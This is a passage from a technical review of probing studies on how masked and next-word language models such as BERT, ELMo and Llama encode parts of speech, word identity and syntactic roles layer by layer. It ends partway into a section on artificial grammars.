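Suppose a network has three layers above the word vectors, and the successive probes score 89, 94, 96 and 97. The improvements are 5, 2 and 1, so the expected layer is $(5 + 4 + 3)/8 = 1.5$. The initial 89 doesn't affect the result. In the real data, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already right at layer 0, so the expected layer for parts of speech describes only the remaining words, whose category depends on context or whose vector the probe can't read well.

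In BERT-large, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software ran separate programs for these tasks in roughly the same order, which explains the word "pipeline" in the paper's title. BERT-base showed the same general order, with each task at about the same position relative to the top of the network.

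Named entities fit this picture less well. The probes got many of them right by layer 1 but kept improving up to the highest layers, perhaps because some distinctions are fine, such as that between an organisation and a place with a government. The two measures also peaked in different layers for the same task. In BERT-large, the largest improvements mostly came in layers 1 to 7, while the largest mixing weights were in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early improvements to easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow statistics.

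They also followed single words through BERT-base. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. Later probes labelled it as an organisation, the sports team, after the probes for semantic roles had identified it as the thing "smoked". In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the early probes labelled "today" as a common noun and a date, and the later ones labelled "china today" as the name of a television network. Each layer has a separately trained probe, so these changes in label don't necessarily mean that the network revised an earlier interpretation. The order of two changes also doesn't prove that the first caused the second.

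*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports a similar order of tasks in BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, and in a multilingual version, but the information for each task was spread over several layers. Nouns and adjectives became harder to identify in later layers, where the probes confused them mainly with other classes that contain many words.

Each probe in Tenney and colleagues' series has access to all the lower layers, so it can't show that a layer has lost anything. The falling capacity does conflict with the results from Liu and colleagues' single-layer probes.

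### Training on more examples reverses the trend

Mamou and colleagues reproduced both trends by changing how much data a classifier could learn from. For each part of speech, they trained a linear classifier to separate words with that tag from all others, and measured how far the tagged words lay from the boundary and on which side. When they trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, the share on the correct side rose with depth, as in Liu and colleagues' results. It fell with depth when they trained on only 10% and tested on the rest. At masked positions, the share rose with both splits.

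A likely reason is that context makes the instances of a word differ. At layer 0, every "the" has the same vector apart from its position information, so a classifier trained on a few examples can recognise the rest. In higher layers, each "the" also carries information about its own sentence, so the classifier needs more examples to find a boundary that leaves all of them on the right side. With plenty of examples, this variation does little harm and the classifier can use the added context to tag words such as "cut", but with few examples the harm outweighs the benefit.

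Capacity is also a stricter measure than accuracy. A single point on the wrong side makes a grouping inseparable, so a probe that gets 97% of tags right still fails by that standard. Clouds can therefore spread and overlap enough to lower capacity while a well-trained probe makes fewer mistakes.

(The shares that Mamou and colleagues report cover only words that have the tag in question. They don't include false alarms, so they aren't the same quantity as Liu and colleagues' accuracy.)

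### Words with several possible tags

If context adds information about category, the effect should be clearest for words whose category depends on context. Mamou and colleagues rebuilt the part-of-speech clouds using only 25 words that each occur with at least three different tags. "Cut", "set", "back" and "close", for example, have four each. This time capacity rose with depth, especially in the middle layers, while the clouds shrank, varied in fewer directions and became less correlated with each other.

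For example, "cut" and "show" can each be a noun ("the cut", "the show") or a verb ("they cut", "they show"). The following coordinates are invented, but they reproduce the pattern.

| Layer | "cut" (noun) | "cut" (verb) | "show" (noun) | "show" (verb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | (−3, 0) | (−3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Middle | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Top | (−2, 0.4) | (−2, −0.4) | (2, 0.4) | (2, −0.4) |

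In the bottom layer, a vertical line separates the two words perfectly, but no line can separate nouns from verbs because both uses of "cut" are at the same point. Attention then brings in information from the neighbouring words. "The" before "cut" moves the representation of "cut" up, and "they" moves it down, so in the middle layer a horizontal line separates the nouns from the verbs.

Meanwhile, the words themselves have become harder to separate. The distance between "cut" and "show" has shrunk from 6 to 4, and each word now covers a stretch of length 2 instead of a single point. The same change therefore lowers the capacity for words and raises the capacity for the categories of these ambiguous words. Mamou and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they plotted the real representations in two dimensions. The tags of a word moved apart as the word's whole cloud grew.

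At the top of the network, the two uses of a word move closer together again. Mamou and colleagues suggest this may be because the last layer has to predict the word's identity. The noun and the verb "cut" share one column in the output table, so when "cut" is a visible target, training pushes both towards that column.

The by-product explanation of categories may work at masked positions, where similar output columns for nouns could be enough to bring those hiding nouns together. But two uses of "cut" have the same column, so something else must move them apart.

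The distinction may help the network fill gaps elsewhere in the sentence. In "the cut on her [MASK]", the network can use the fact that "cut" is an injury, and so a noun, to favour "hand" or "knee". Training would then reward a representation of "cut" that makes its category available at other positions.

But simply mixing in neighbouring words might also be enough. Hewitt and Liang trained a linear probe on a version of ELMo with trained word vectors but random weights in the layers that combine words. The probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for probes on the two combining layers of the fully trained ELMo. A random mixture evidently contains enough of the neighbouring words for a probe to work out most ambiguous tags. Mamou and colleagues measured an untrained BERT, but only on ordinary part-of-speech clouds. Repeating that measurement on the 25 ambiguous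 words would show how much of the rise comes from training.

Some of these ambiguities are also subtle. The three tags of "come" are all verb forms, and two differ only in whether the verb is an infinitive or in the present tense. The rise in capacity therefore involves more than telling nouns from verbs.

### Determiners spread out, nouns barely change

By contrast, context adds little when a category has very few words. Mamou and colleagues compared closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, which rarely gain new members, with open classes, such as nouns and verbs, which often do. From the bottom to the top of the network, the clouds for closed classes grew in radius and dimension and their capacity fell considerably, while the clouds for open classes hardly changed.

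In the first layer, the cloud of determiners consists of a few tight clumps far from everything else, so spreading them out can only make them harder to separate. The cloud of nouns is already scattered over a large region, so it hardly grows when context spreads each noun a little, and context also helps move nouns away from verbs. For both parts of speech and semantic tags, the more different words a cloud contained, the better its capacity held up between the first layer and the last.

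The division into open and closed classes was a bit rough. The lists put numerals in a closed class, although there are infinitely many, and put foreign words in both classes. The relation to the number of words is better evidence because it doesn't depend on these lists.

The upper layers can evidently separate categories when the training task rewards it directly, so depth doesn't inevitably reduce separation. Mamou and colleagues trained BERT further on part-of-speech tagging. After one update, capacity for visible words was 0.09 clouds per dimension, about 60% of its value at the bottom of the network. After 50 updates, it was 0.24, about 60% above the bottom value, and the tagging score had risen from 0.04 to 0.87. Capacity at masked positions barely changed, though this training included no masks.

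### Does the probe recognise the category or the word?

A probe can get most tags right by recognising words, so a difference between layers may reflect how easily the probe can recognise words in each. Hewitt and Liang checked this with a control task that gives each word a random tag. From ELMo's first layer to its second, the linear probe's accuracy fell by only 0.6 points on the real tags but by ten times as much on the random ones. Words were therefore harder to recognise in the second layer, which could explain the small loss on real tags even if that layer kept all the contextual information about category.

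This plausibly explains the dip in BERT's upper layers too, and it agrees with Mamou and colleagues' finding that word clouds lose capacity with depth.

Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies "selectivity" and recommend probes with high selectivity. Linear probes and small probes do well on this measure. When Hewitt and Liang cut a probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy fell by about 12 points on random tags but only 0.1 points on real tags. Large probes also made some odd mistakes, such as often tagging "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name, although the network itself may never combine them.

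*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the control's assumption that success on random tags must be due to the probe alone because a network can't contain information about them. When an untrained network replaced the trained one, accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially for all three kinds of probe that the study compared, so this accuracy depends on the representations as well.

That objection is right, but it weakens comparisons between probes more than comparisons between layers. If the probe stays the same and only the layer changes, accuracy on random tags is a reasonable measure of how easy it is to recognise words in that layer, though not a pure measure of how much a probe can memorise.

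### What a layer adds to the word vector

Control tasks show that word recognition affects the comparison, but they don't remove its effect. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, found a way to do that. Researchers had usually trained one probe on a layer $\phi$ and another on a baseline $B$, here the word vector from layer 0, and compared their performance:

$$\text{Perf}(\phi) - \text{Perf}(B)$$

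Conditional probing instead gives both probes the word vector:

$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \text{Perf}([B;0])$$

The brackets mean that the probe receives the two vectors joined end to end. The second probe receives zeros in place of the layer.

Suppose that a probe on the word vector tags 92 of 100 words correctly, and a probe on some upper layer tags 85 correctly, including the eight that the first probe gets wrong. The usual comparison gives 85 − 92 = −7, which suggests that the layer adds no information. But a probe given both vectors could in principle tag all 100 correctly, so the conditional result is 100 − 92 = +8. The layer has lost some of the information in the word vector, but it also contains information that the word vector lacks.

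Hewitt and colleagues measured, in bits, how much a linear probe reduces uncertainty about a word's part-of-speech tag. In RoBERTa, a probe on the word vector left 0.34 bits of uncertainty, and a probe on the first layer left 0.15. Part-of-speech information declined in the later layers under the usual comparison, but with conditional probing it lasted much deeper into the network, and only the information already in the word vector decayed.

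ELMo gave a similar result. By the usual comparison, the gain over the word vector was 0.20 bits in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. With conditional probing it was 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent loss between layers disappeared. For named entities in RoBERTa, conditioning on the word vector made no difference, perhaps because the word vector contains less information about them.

Conditional probing gives the best evidence that separation can fall while tagging accuracy rises, because it separates the two sources of information and finds that one declines while the other remains. Mamou and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the geometry of BERT's clouds, but they did not measure how much each source contributes.

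*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) extends the approach by adding a ceiling, the best prediction that the full input would allow. It also allows the baseline to be any information that suits the question, not just another layer. For Liu and colleagues' tagging scores, layer 0 can serve as the baseline, and the best specialised tagger they cite, which scores 97.96, can stand in for the ceiling. Layer 6 of BERT-base then covers 87% of the distance from baseline to ceiling and layer 12 covers 77%, although their raw scores differ by less than one point.

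### Whether the pipeline order holds

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the claim that BERT handles surface features, grammar and meaning in successive layers, and concluded that the claim "lacks conclusive empirical support". Their probe, GridLoc, also accounts for a token's position in the text, the round of training and the random seed. With it, they found stronger regularities than those across layers, and they doubt that depth is the best way to explain how BERT works.

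Tenney and colleagues' two measures disagreed, which already gave some reason for caution. The expected layer also depends on the examples, since a task with many easy cases above layer 0 will get a low expected layer even if its hard cases need the whole network.

The account of visible words, however, doesn't depend on the pipeline's order of tasks, such as parts of speech before coreference. It requires only that, within a single task, information about the word fades with depth, while contextual information about its category appears early and lasts.

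### Word identity and inflection in newer models

Most of this work used BERT, RoBERTa or ELMo. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, from BERT-base to next-word models with seven or eight billion parameters, such as Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It trained probes to predict two properties of visible words. One was the lexeme, the dictionary word that forms like "walk" and "walked" share. The other was inflection, such as the plural, or the past tense in "walked" and "jumped".

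In English, linear probes identified the lexeme with 80% to 100% accuracy in the lowest layers. Accuracy fell with depth in every family of models, most of all in BERT and DeBERTa, a later masked model. Accuracy for inflection stayed at about 90% or more throughout. The other five languages mostly followed the same pattern, and lexeme accuracy fell most in Turkish, from 95% to 25%. This looks a lot like Mamou and colleagues' result of five years earlier, in which words lost much more separation than categories, and extends the pattern to much larger models trained on a different task.

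Part of the difference may come from the tasks. As Li and Subramani acknowledge, there are thousands of lexemes and only a handful of inflections, so a modest blurring of the representations lowers accuracy more on lexemes. Inflection is also often visible in the word itself, as in the "-ed" of "walked", so high accuracy on it needn't reflect any use of context.

They also used Hewitt and Liang's control and found a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for lexemes. A near-zero selectivity for lexemes is expected even in a layer that preserves every word perfectly, because the lexeme and the random tag both depend almost entirely on which word is present. A probe that identifies words will therefore do well on both.

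Each layer adds the output of its attention to a running total. In the middle layers, probes on the attention output alone identified only about 20% to 40% of lexemes, while probes on the running total identified 60% to 90%. Probes for inflection did nearly as well on the attention output as on the total. Attention seems to add relatively little information about the word's own identity, which persists mainly because each layer adds to the running total instead of replacing it.

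Li and Subramani could also change the inflection that a probe detected. They took the average difference between, say, past-tense forms and "-ing" forms, added it to the representation of "jumped", and found that the probe now favoured "-ing". This shows that a simple direction distinguishes the two forms, but not that the model uses that direction, because they checked the effect with the probe and not with the model's own predictions.

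### Phrases before clauses

*Derivational Probing* (2025) applies the expected layer to grammatical structure. Its probe represents each word $i$ by $m_i$, a weighted mix of the word's vectors from all layers up to the current one. It learns a matrix $B$ such that the distance $\|Bm_i - Bm_j\|$ approximates the number of links between words $i$ and $j$ in the sentence's dependency tree. A standard algorithm rebuilds the tree from these distances, and the score is the share of correct links.

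The study used 50,000 single-clause sentences, such as "The concert caused a major stir". In both sizes of BERT, the links within phrases, like those in "a major stir", had a lower expected layer than the links from the verb to "concert" and "stir". In GPT-2, a next-word model, the two kinds of link appeared at about the same depth. BERT's order fits the early gains in tagging, since the words next to "cut" are often enough to show whether it is a noun. But links within a phrase also tend to span fewer words, so BERT may resolve short links before long ones, whatever their place in the sentence.

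The study also tested whether the layer at which clause structure appears affects predictions. BERT had to prefer "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" to the same sentence with "avoids". When BERT-base failed, the structure tended to appear too early, and when BERT-large failed, it tended to appear too late. *Derivational Probing* takes this as a sign that there is a best range of layers for clause structure to appear in. That seems a lot to conclude when BERT-base got only 16 of 1,000 sentence pairs wrong and BERT-large 17, and the two models' errors point in opposite directions.

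### Function words as "magnets"

Apart from the capacity measurements, all the evidence on layers so far comes from trained classifiers. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) looked for linguistic structure using only the lengths and angles of the representations. For a token with vector $u$, they took every token vector $v$ in the same text and fitted a straight line that predicts the length $\|v\|$ from the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $v$. If the fit is good, they call $u$ a magnet, which is attracting if vectors that point the same way as $u$ are longer and repelling if they are shorter. The names are metaphors, since the measure is a correlation and doesn't show that one vector changes another.

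In the early layers, repelling magnets were mostly function words such as determiners and conjunctions. The correlation between a token's magnet strength and whether it was a function or a content word reached about 0.8. This pattern appeared in BERT, GPT-2 and three newer next-word models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and it weakened in deeper layers. Measuring magnet strength involves no labels or probes, yet it reveals a very coarse distinction between word categories.

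Liu, Srinivasan and Penn then replaced strong magnets with zeros in versions of BERT that they had trained further, one on tagging and one on judging whether a text is positive or negative. In layer 1, removing the repelling magnets cut tagging accuracy to 7%, while removing as many random tokens left it at 74%. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 61%, compared with 78% for random tokens. In layer 12, removing attracting magnets left tagging at 90% but cut sentiment to 70%, compared with 90% for random tokens. (The paper gives the original accuracies as 91.5% for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment. These are probably the wrong way round, because tagging still scored 94.9% after the removal of magnets in layer 10.)

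Random tokens are a poor comparison for the drop to 7%. Early magnets are mostly function words, which are among the most useful clues to the categories of other words. For example, "cut" is a noun after "the" and a verb after "will". Removing these words would hurt tagging whether or not it mattered that they were magnets. A better comparison would be to remove function words that aren't magnets, if the early layers contain enough of them.

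## Three training objectives compared layer by layer

Experiments on BERT alone can't show how much of its word-category structure comes from masked prediction and how much from the architecture or the text. Voita and colleagues therefore trained three copies of a six-layer network, with the same initial weights and the same English sentences, each on a different task: predicting masked words, predicting the next word, or translating from English. The main results come from training on 5.8 million sentences, and they held for other amounts of text (2.5 to 38 million sentences), a second language pair and other random initial weights.

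The translation network has an encoder, which processes the English sentence, and a decoder, which produces the German or French translation. Voita and colleagues analysed only the encoder, which does not predict a word at any position.

They expected each task to determine what information the layers keep. A network that predicts the next word, for example, doesn't need to preserve details of the current word that don't affect what follows.

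### Estimating how much of the word remains

To test this, Voita and colleagues estimated the mutual information between a word and its representation at each layer. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $X$ is the input word and $C$ is a discrete description of its representation, then

$$I(X;C) = \sum_{x,c} p(x,c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}$$

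Suppose the only words are "is" and "was", and they are equally common. If $C$ always determines which one is present, the mutual information is 1 bit. If each value of $C$ goes with "is" half the time and "was" half the time, it is 0 bits. If each value goes with one of the words 90% of the time, it is 0.53 bits.

A representation in this network is a list of 512 numbers. Voita and colleagues collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted their representations at each layer into 10,000 clusters, or about 500 per cluster. $C$ is the cluster a representation belongs to. If the clusters at some layer mix different words, the estimate for that layer goes down. Clustering is necessary because almost every list is unique. If each list were a separate value of $C$, every representation would identify its word perfectly, and the estimate would be the same at every layer.

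Clustering groups representations by their overall distance, so it can miss information that affects distance only a little. A lower estimate means that the word has less effect on where a representation lies, but the word may still be recoverable.

### Information about the word falls and then returns

In the next-word network, information about the input word fell from layer to layer. It fell much less sharply in the translation encoder. In the masked network, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call these two phases "context encoding" and "token reconstruction".

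All the words were visible in this test, so the word to predict was the same as the input word. A second test separated the two by using positions where a random word had replaced the original. Information about the random word fell with depth, while information about the original rose. The original was absent from the input at these positions, so the upper layers must have predicted it from context. In ordinary text, the same process would predict the visible word, which is why information about it appears to come back.

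A layer as a whole can't contain information that the layer below had lost, because everything in it is computed from the layer below. But a single position can receive information from other positions, and Voita and colleagues conclude that the recovered information came from there. Some of it may have been at that position all along. Each layer adds to the existing representation, so information about the word could have remained in directions that the clusters didn't capture.

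They checked the result using nearest neighbours. For each of 100 words, they mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of the ten words whose input vectors were most similar to its own, then counted how many of the closest representations belonged to the same word. The curves closely matched those from the clusters. But this test also depends on distance, so it has the same main weakness as the clustering test.

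The recovery may also be weaker in other masked models. In Li and Subramani's experiments, probes for a visible word's dictionary form lost accuracy with depth in BERT, and lost more than in most other models. Accuracy could still rise slightly near the top, but the result suggests that a full recovery of the word depends on the network or the measure.

### Syntactic categories are most prominent in the middle

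The masked network's middle layers lose information about the word, but they gain information about how the sentence uses it. Voita and colleagues measured this with supertags from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which are much more detailed than parts of speech. In "Marie Curie cut the ribbon", the supertag of "cut" is

$$(S\backslash NP)/NP$$

"Cut" needs a noun phrase on its right ("the ribbon") and then one on its left ("Marie Curie") to form a sentence, $S$. "Slept" needs only a noun phrase on its left, so its supertag is $S\backslash NP$. Both words are past-tense verbs, so a part-of-speech tagger gives them the same label.

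For each occurrence of a word, the study found the closest representations at the same layer and measured what share of them had the same supertag. In the masked network, this share declined in the upper layers. The supertags came from an automatic tagger, so some were wrong, but every layer used the same labels, so these errors can't easily explain a change across layers.

In the bottom layer, the nearest neighbours of the verb "cut" are other occurrences of "cut", including the noun in "the cut healed". As higher layers add context, a verb like "opened" in a similar sentence can become a closer neighbour than the noun "cut". Near the top, training favours bringing the two uses of "cut" back together, since they share an output column, and moving "opened" away. The representation of a visible word is therefore most general somewhere in the middle, where it depends most on the word's syntactic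 role and least on its identity.

This agrees with the capacity measurements for words with several possible tags, which rose most in BERT's middle layers, and with the small decline in tagging accuracy towards the top layers.

The identity of the words immediately to the left and right affected the masked network's nearest neighbours most at the second layer, and less in later layers.

The next-word network changed differently from layer to layer. Voita and colleagues split each supertag into a part about the words to the left and a part about the words to the right. The network first built up the left part, then lost it while forming the right part. Its upper layers represent what is likely to come next more than the role of the current word.

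The network receives no word at a masked position, so it has no information about an input word to lose there. In plots of the masked network's representations of "is", "are", "was" and "were", the masked occurrences formed their own cluster in the first layer and then gradually joined the words they hid. Category and word can therefore both become clearer from the first layer to the last, as they did in the capacity measurements, and the peak in the middle layers applies only to visible words.

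### What is special to masking

The three tasks differ in several ways at once.

| Task | Context | Word to predict at a position | Altered input | Information about the input word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked prediction | Both sides | The original word there | Yes | Falls, then recovers |
| Next-word prediction | Left side | The following word | No | Falls |
| Translation (encoder) | Both sides | None | No | Falls slightly |

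The translation encoder also uses context from both sides but shows no recovery, so two-sided context isn't enough to produce the two phases. The recovery makes sense if the masked network has to output a word at the position where that word came in.

But a network that only had to reproduce its input could copy each word from bottom to top, with no need for context. Altering the input prevents this, because half of the visible targets are random replacements. Let $p$ be the probability that context alone gives to the visible word, and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The probability that a visible target is the original word is then

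$$\frac{p}{p + 1/V}$$

The vocabulary here had about 32,000 tokens. A visible word is 97% likely to be the original if context gives it a probability of one in 1,000, but only 24% likely if context gives it one in 100,000. In the second case, the best prediction puts most of its probability on other words. The network therefore has to compare even a visible word with its context to predict the original well.

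In one experiment, Voita and colleagues separated the effect of altered input from the effect of the prediction task. They stopped the other positions in a sentence from attending to a chosen word at one layer, and measured how much the representations of those positions changed. Rare words had an extreme influence on other positions at every layer of the next-word network and at the first layer of the translation encoder. In the lower layers of the masked network, rare words were not the most influential. When Voita and colleagues retrained the other two networks with 10% of their input words replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared. So the weaker influence of rare words in masked models comes from unreliable input, and models trained on other tasks can show it too.

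They did not train a masked network without random replacements, or one that used only left context. Training such networks would show which ingredient matters most for the two phases.

Masked and next-word models also seem to differ in how much they compress a text as a whole. *Layer by Layer* (2025) measured the entropy of the representations of a whole prompt, which is lower when a layer compresses its input more. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, while that of Pythia, a next-word model, dipped strongly in the middle layers. This is consistent with the loss of word information in the masked network, because a position can lose information about its own word and gain as much about its neighbours, leaving the text as a whole hardly compressed.

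### Categories and words at masked positions in a large model

Masked models are now much larger than the ones in these experiments. LLaDA-8B, for example, has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in masks over many steps. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (Lu, 2026) masked 40% of the tokens in short Wikipedia passages and had the model fill them in over 32 steps. At each step, the paper used linear probes to predict the part of speech and the exact token from the final layer at the masked positions.

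The part-of-speech probe was right 58% of the time at the first step and 60% at the last, compared with 13% and 16% for the exact token. Broad categories were much easier to read than words from the start, as one would expect if context narrows down the category before the word.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret, though, because there were over 3,400 possible tokens and a third of the test tokens never appeared in the probe's training data. For tokens that did appear, the probe's final accuracy was 23%. The model did much better. In the run that Lu examined most closely, it got 62% right among the tokens on which its prediction was settled from the first step. The representations therefore contained a good deal of information about words that the probe had too little data to learn to extract. Since Lu probed only the last layer, the experiment can't show whether categories appear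 in earlier layers than words.

### Function words in masked and next-word models

Next-word models also separate parts of speech, so masking can't be necessary for that separation. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) compared how masked and next-word models arrange parts of speech at visible words. The masked models were ModernBERT and BigBird-RoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa for long texts, and the next-word models were Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B.

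They used two measures. The first is intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which representations vary around a given point. To estimate it, they counted a token's neighbours within some distance $r$ and within a shorter distance $\tau r$. In $d$ dimensions the volume of a ball grows as $r^d$, so the smaller ball should contain a share $\tau^d$ of the neighbours. If $k_B$ and $k_A$ are the average counts in the larger and smaller balls,

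$$d = \frac{\log(k_A/k_B)}{\log \tau}$$

For example, if halving the distance reduces the number of neighbours from 80 to 10, the dimension is 3.

The other measure, information imbalance, shows how much tokens' nearest neighbours change between two layers. Each token's nearest neighbour in one layer has a rank among that token's neighbours in the other layer. The average of these ranks, divided by half the number of tokens, is close to 0 if the neighbours stay the same and close to 1 if they are unrelated. In a text of 1,200 tokens, an average rank of 60 gives an information imbalance of 0.1.

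Vallisa and colleagues applied both measures to 539 documents and report that function words, such as determiners and prepositions, expand into more dimensions earlier than content words do, and also contract earlier. ModernBERT fits this pattern well. Its function words reached a broad plateau in the middle layers, before the content words peaked, and its determiners contracted sharply at layer 16. The other models fit it less well. In Gemma, verbs and adverbs peaked early along with the function words. In BigBird-RoBERTa, the dimension of determiners and pronouns fell over the first half of the network, and then all the categories peaked together at layer 13.

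The two kinds of model differed most clearly in the neighbourhoods of function words. In the masked models, these neighbourhoods changed less from their first-layer arrangement than those of other words did. In the next-word models, they were furthest from their first-layer arrangement in the middle layers. Vallisa and colleagues suggest that a masked model can connect "the" to its noun almost at once, while a next-word model can do so only after processing the noun.

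This can't be right for the representation of "the" itself, because in a next-word model no position receives information from words to its right, at any layer. A better explanation is that the model has to predict the following noun at the position of "the". The representation of "the" would then move away from other determiners and towards whatever distinguishes the likely next words, much as in Voita and colleagues' next-word network.

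In the masked models, function words such as "the" do take in information from the rest of the text. Vallisa and colleagues averaged the representations of all the function words in a medical abstract and trained a classifier to predict the abstract's specialty, such as cardiology. In both masked models, accuracy rose steeply around layer 19 and almost matched the accuracy achieved with content words. Function words carry almost no medical information on their own, so nearly all of this information must have come from context.

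A classifier that saw only the two measures, not the representations, recognised function words with 87.8% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.830 when it was given the values from every layer of all four models together. F1 combines the share of function words that the classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. The paper's text gives 0.878 as the F1 score, but the table shows that this is the accuracy. Shuffling each token's values reduced accuracy to 59.3% and F1 to 0.389.

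With one model at a time, accuracy was between 80% and 81% for all four models, so the measures separate function words from content words about equally well in masked and next-word models. However, the separation may reflect repetition rather than grammar. "The" can occur dozens of times in a document, while most nouns occur only a few times. A function word therefore has many near-copies of itself among its possible neighbours, and this alone would change both measures. Comparing function words with content words that occur equally often in the same document would show how much of the separation depends on repetition.

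The four models also differ in size, training text and design, and any of these could cause a difference between the pairs. Voita and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own networks.

### Groups of features in Llama-3-8B

A next-word model also has identifiable features for parts of speech, though not one for each category. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, looked for them in Llama-3-8B with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 131,072. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as "verb".

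Bondielli and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of 17 parts of speech and ranked the features by how strongly they counted in favour of that part of speech. They then kept just enough of the top features that at least 95% of the words in that category activated one or more of them. Near the top of the network, nouns needed 34 features, proper nouns 60 and prepositions 16. The groups for all 17 parts of speech together contained 498 features, and a classifier using only these did about as well as one using the full set.

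About 12% of the 498 features belonged to more than one group, and features for one tag were often active on words with another tag. Some groups seem to be collections of features for particular words. Bondielli and colleagues point out that a category with a few fixed forms needs only a few word-specific features and no feature for the category as a whole.

They also ran Hewitt and Liang's control, which assigns each word a random tag. Accuracy was 54% on the random tags and 88% on the real ones. The average F1 score across tags was 0.42 on the random tags. For the real tags, the paper's text gives 0.97 but its table gives 0.78. The table's figure fits the size of the reported gap.

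Bondielli and colleagues conclude that word identity plays only a minor role, but another of their results makes this doubtful. A probe on the input vectors, before any layer had added context, also reached 88% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.78, so the word alone was enough to match the sparse features. The random tags are harder to learn because they have no pattern, while real nouns have similar vectors, so a probe can apply what it learns from some nouns to others. The control therefore shows that words of the same class have something in common in the model, but not that the model derives their class from context.

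This fits the by-product explanation, which needs words of the same class to have similar vectors, although that explanation concerns output vectors and this test used input vectors. The study didn't change any features to see whether the model's predictions depended on them. Its results do suggest that the groups are a stable property of the model, because the total was 530 features at layer 2, 501 at layer 15 and 498 at layer 30, even though the number for prepositions fell from 71 to 16.

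### Models matched in size and training text

Voita and colleagues proposed that masked training gives better representations for other tasks because a next-word model loses information about the current word and has no access to the words after it. Two studies from 2025 compared the objectives in much larger models, keeping model size and training text the same across objectives.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained masked and next-word models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, then trained each model further on various tasks. Only the three named-entity datasets required a label for each word, so the study has no results for part-of-speech tagging. These are the average F1 scores for named entities, out of 100.

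| Parameters | Masked, 40% of tokens | Masked, best rate | Next-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 million | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| 610 million | 92.2 | 92.8 | 92.7 |
| 1 billion | 92.5 | 92.9 | 92.5 |

The two objectives seem to have done equally well on names. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues write that next-word training did better by a substantial margin at the middle size, but the margin was only half a point, and it disappears when the masked model hides 20% of its training text instead of 40%.

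Scores rose faster with next-word training. After 1,000 steps, the 610-million-parameter next-word model scored 87.0 and the masked one 83.2. One reason may be that a next-word model computes a loss at every token, while this masked model computed one at only 40% of tokens.

Among the largest models, masked training did far better at answering questions about a passage, averaging 70.3 against 44.5. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that recognising names depends less on context from both sides. That seems plausible, since a name such as "Paris" is often recognisable from the word itself, while finding an answer requires comparing distant parts of a text.

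These scores can't show what the layers contained after the original training. The further training changed the whole network and let every position attend to words on both sides, even in the next-word models. A next-word model could therefore learn to use the right-hand context while learning to label names. Testing whether it had represented the categories equally well beforehand would require probes on the frozen layers.

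The other study, *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), presents the Ettin models, which come in masked and next-word pairs from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair share the same design and training text, up to 2 trillion tokens. The study reports no token-level tagging. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the masked model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, compared with 88.2 for the next-word model with 400 million. Next-word models did better on average at tasks that involve generating text.

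The two studies disagree about whether it helps to start with next-word training and switch to masked training later. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that it does. Weller and colleagues found that 50 billion tokens of masked training weren't enough for a next-word Ettin model to catch up with its masked counterpart on MNLI. They think the other study probably got a different result because it used less training text, which makes the faster start of next-word training matter more. The smaller amount of text could also explain the named-entity scores.

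The Ettin models are well suited to testing directly how masking affects word categories, because Weller and colleagues have released both the masked and the next-word model in each pair, along with more than 200 intermediate versions. Measuring capacity or supertag neighbours in each layer would show whether the masked models still have their most general representations in the middle layers, and whether the next-word models still lose information about the current word from lower to higher layers.

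## Artificial grammars in which the best possible predictor is known

In ordinary text, nobody knows the true probability of each word in a gap. Researchers can measure BERT's loss, but they can't say how far it is from the lowest possible loss, or what a perfect predictor would have to infer about the gap. They can calculate both if a program generates the text from a grammar with known probabilities. Several groups have trained networks on such text and compared them with the best possible predictor.

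These grammars are also the best case for the proposal that BERT uses categories to predict words, because in some of them a predictor only needs to work out the gap's category from the context.

### Splitting a prediction by category

Write $c$ for the visible words around a gap. A word such as "cut" can belong to several categories, so its probability is a sum over all categories $k$:

$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_k P(k \mid c)\, P(w \mid k, c)$$

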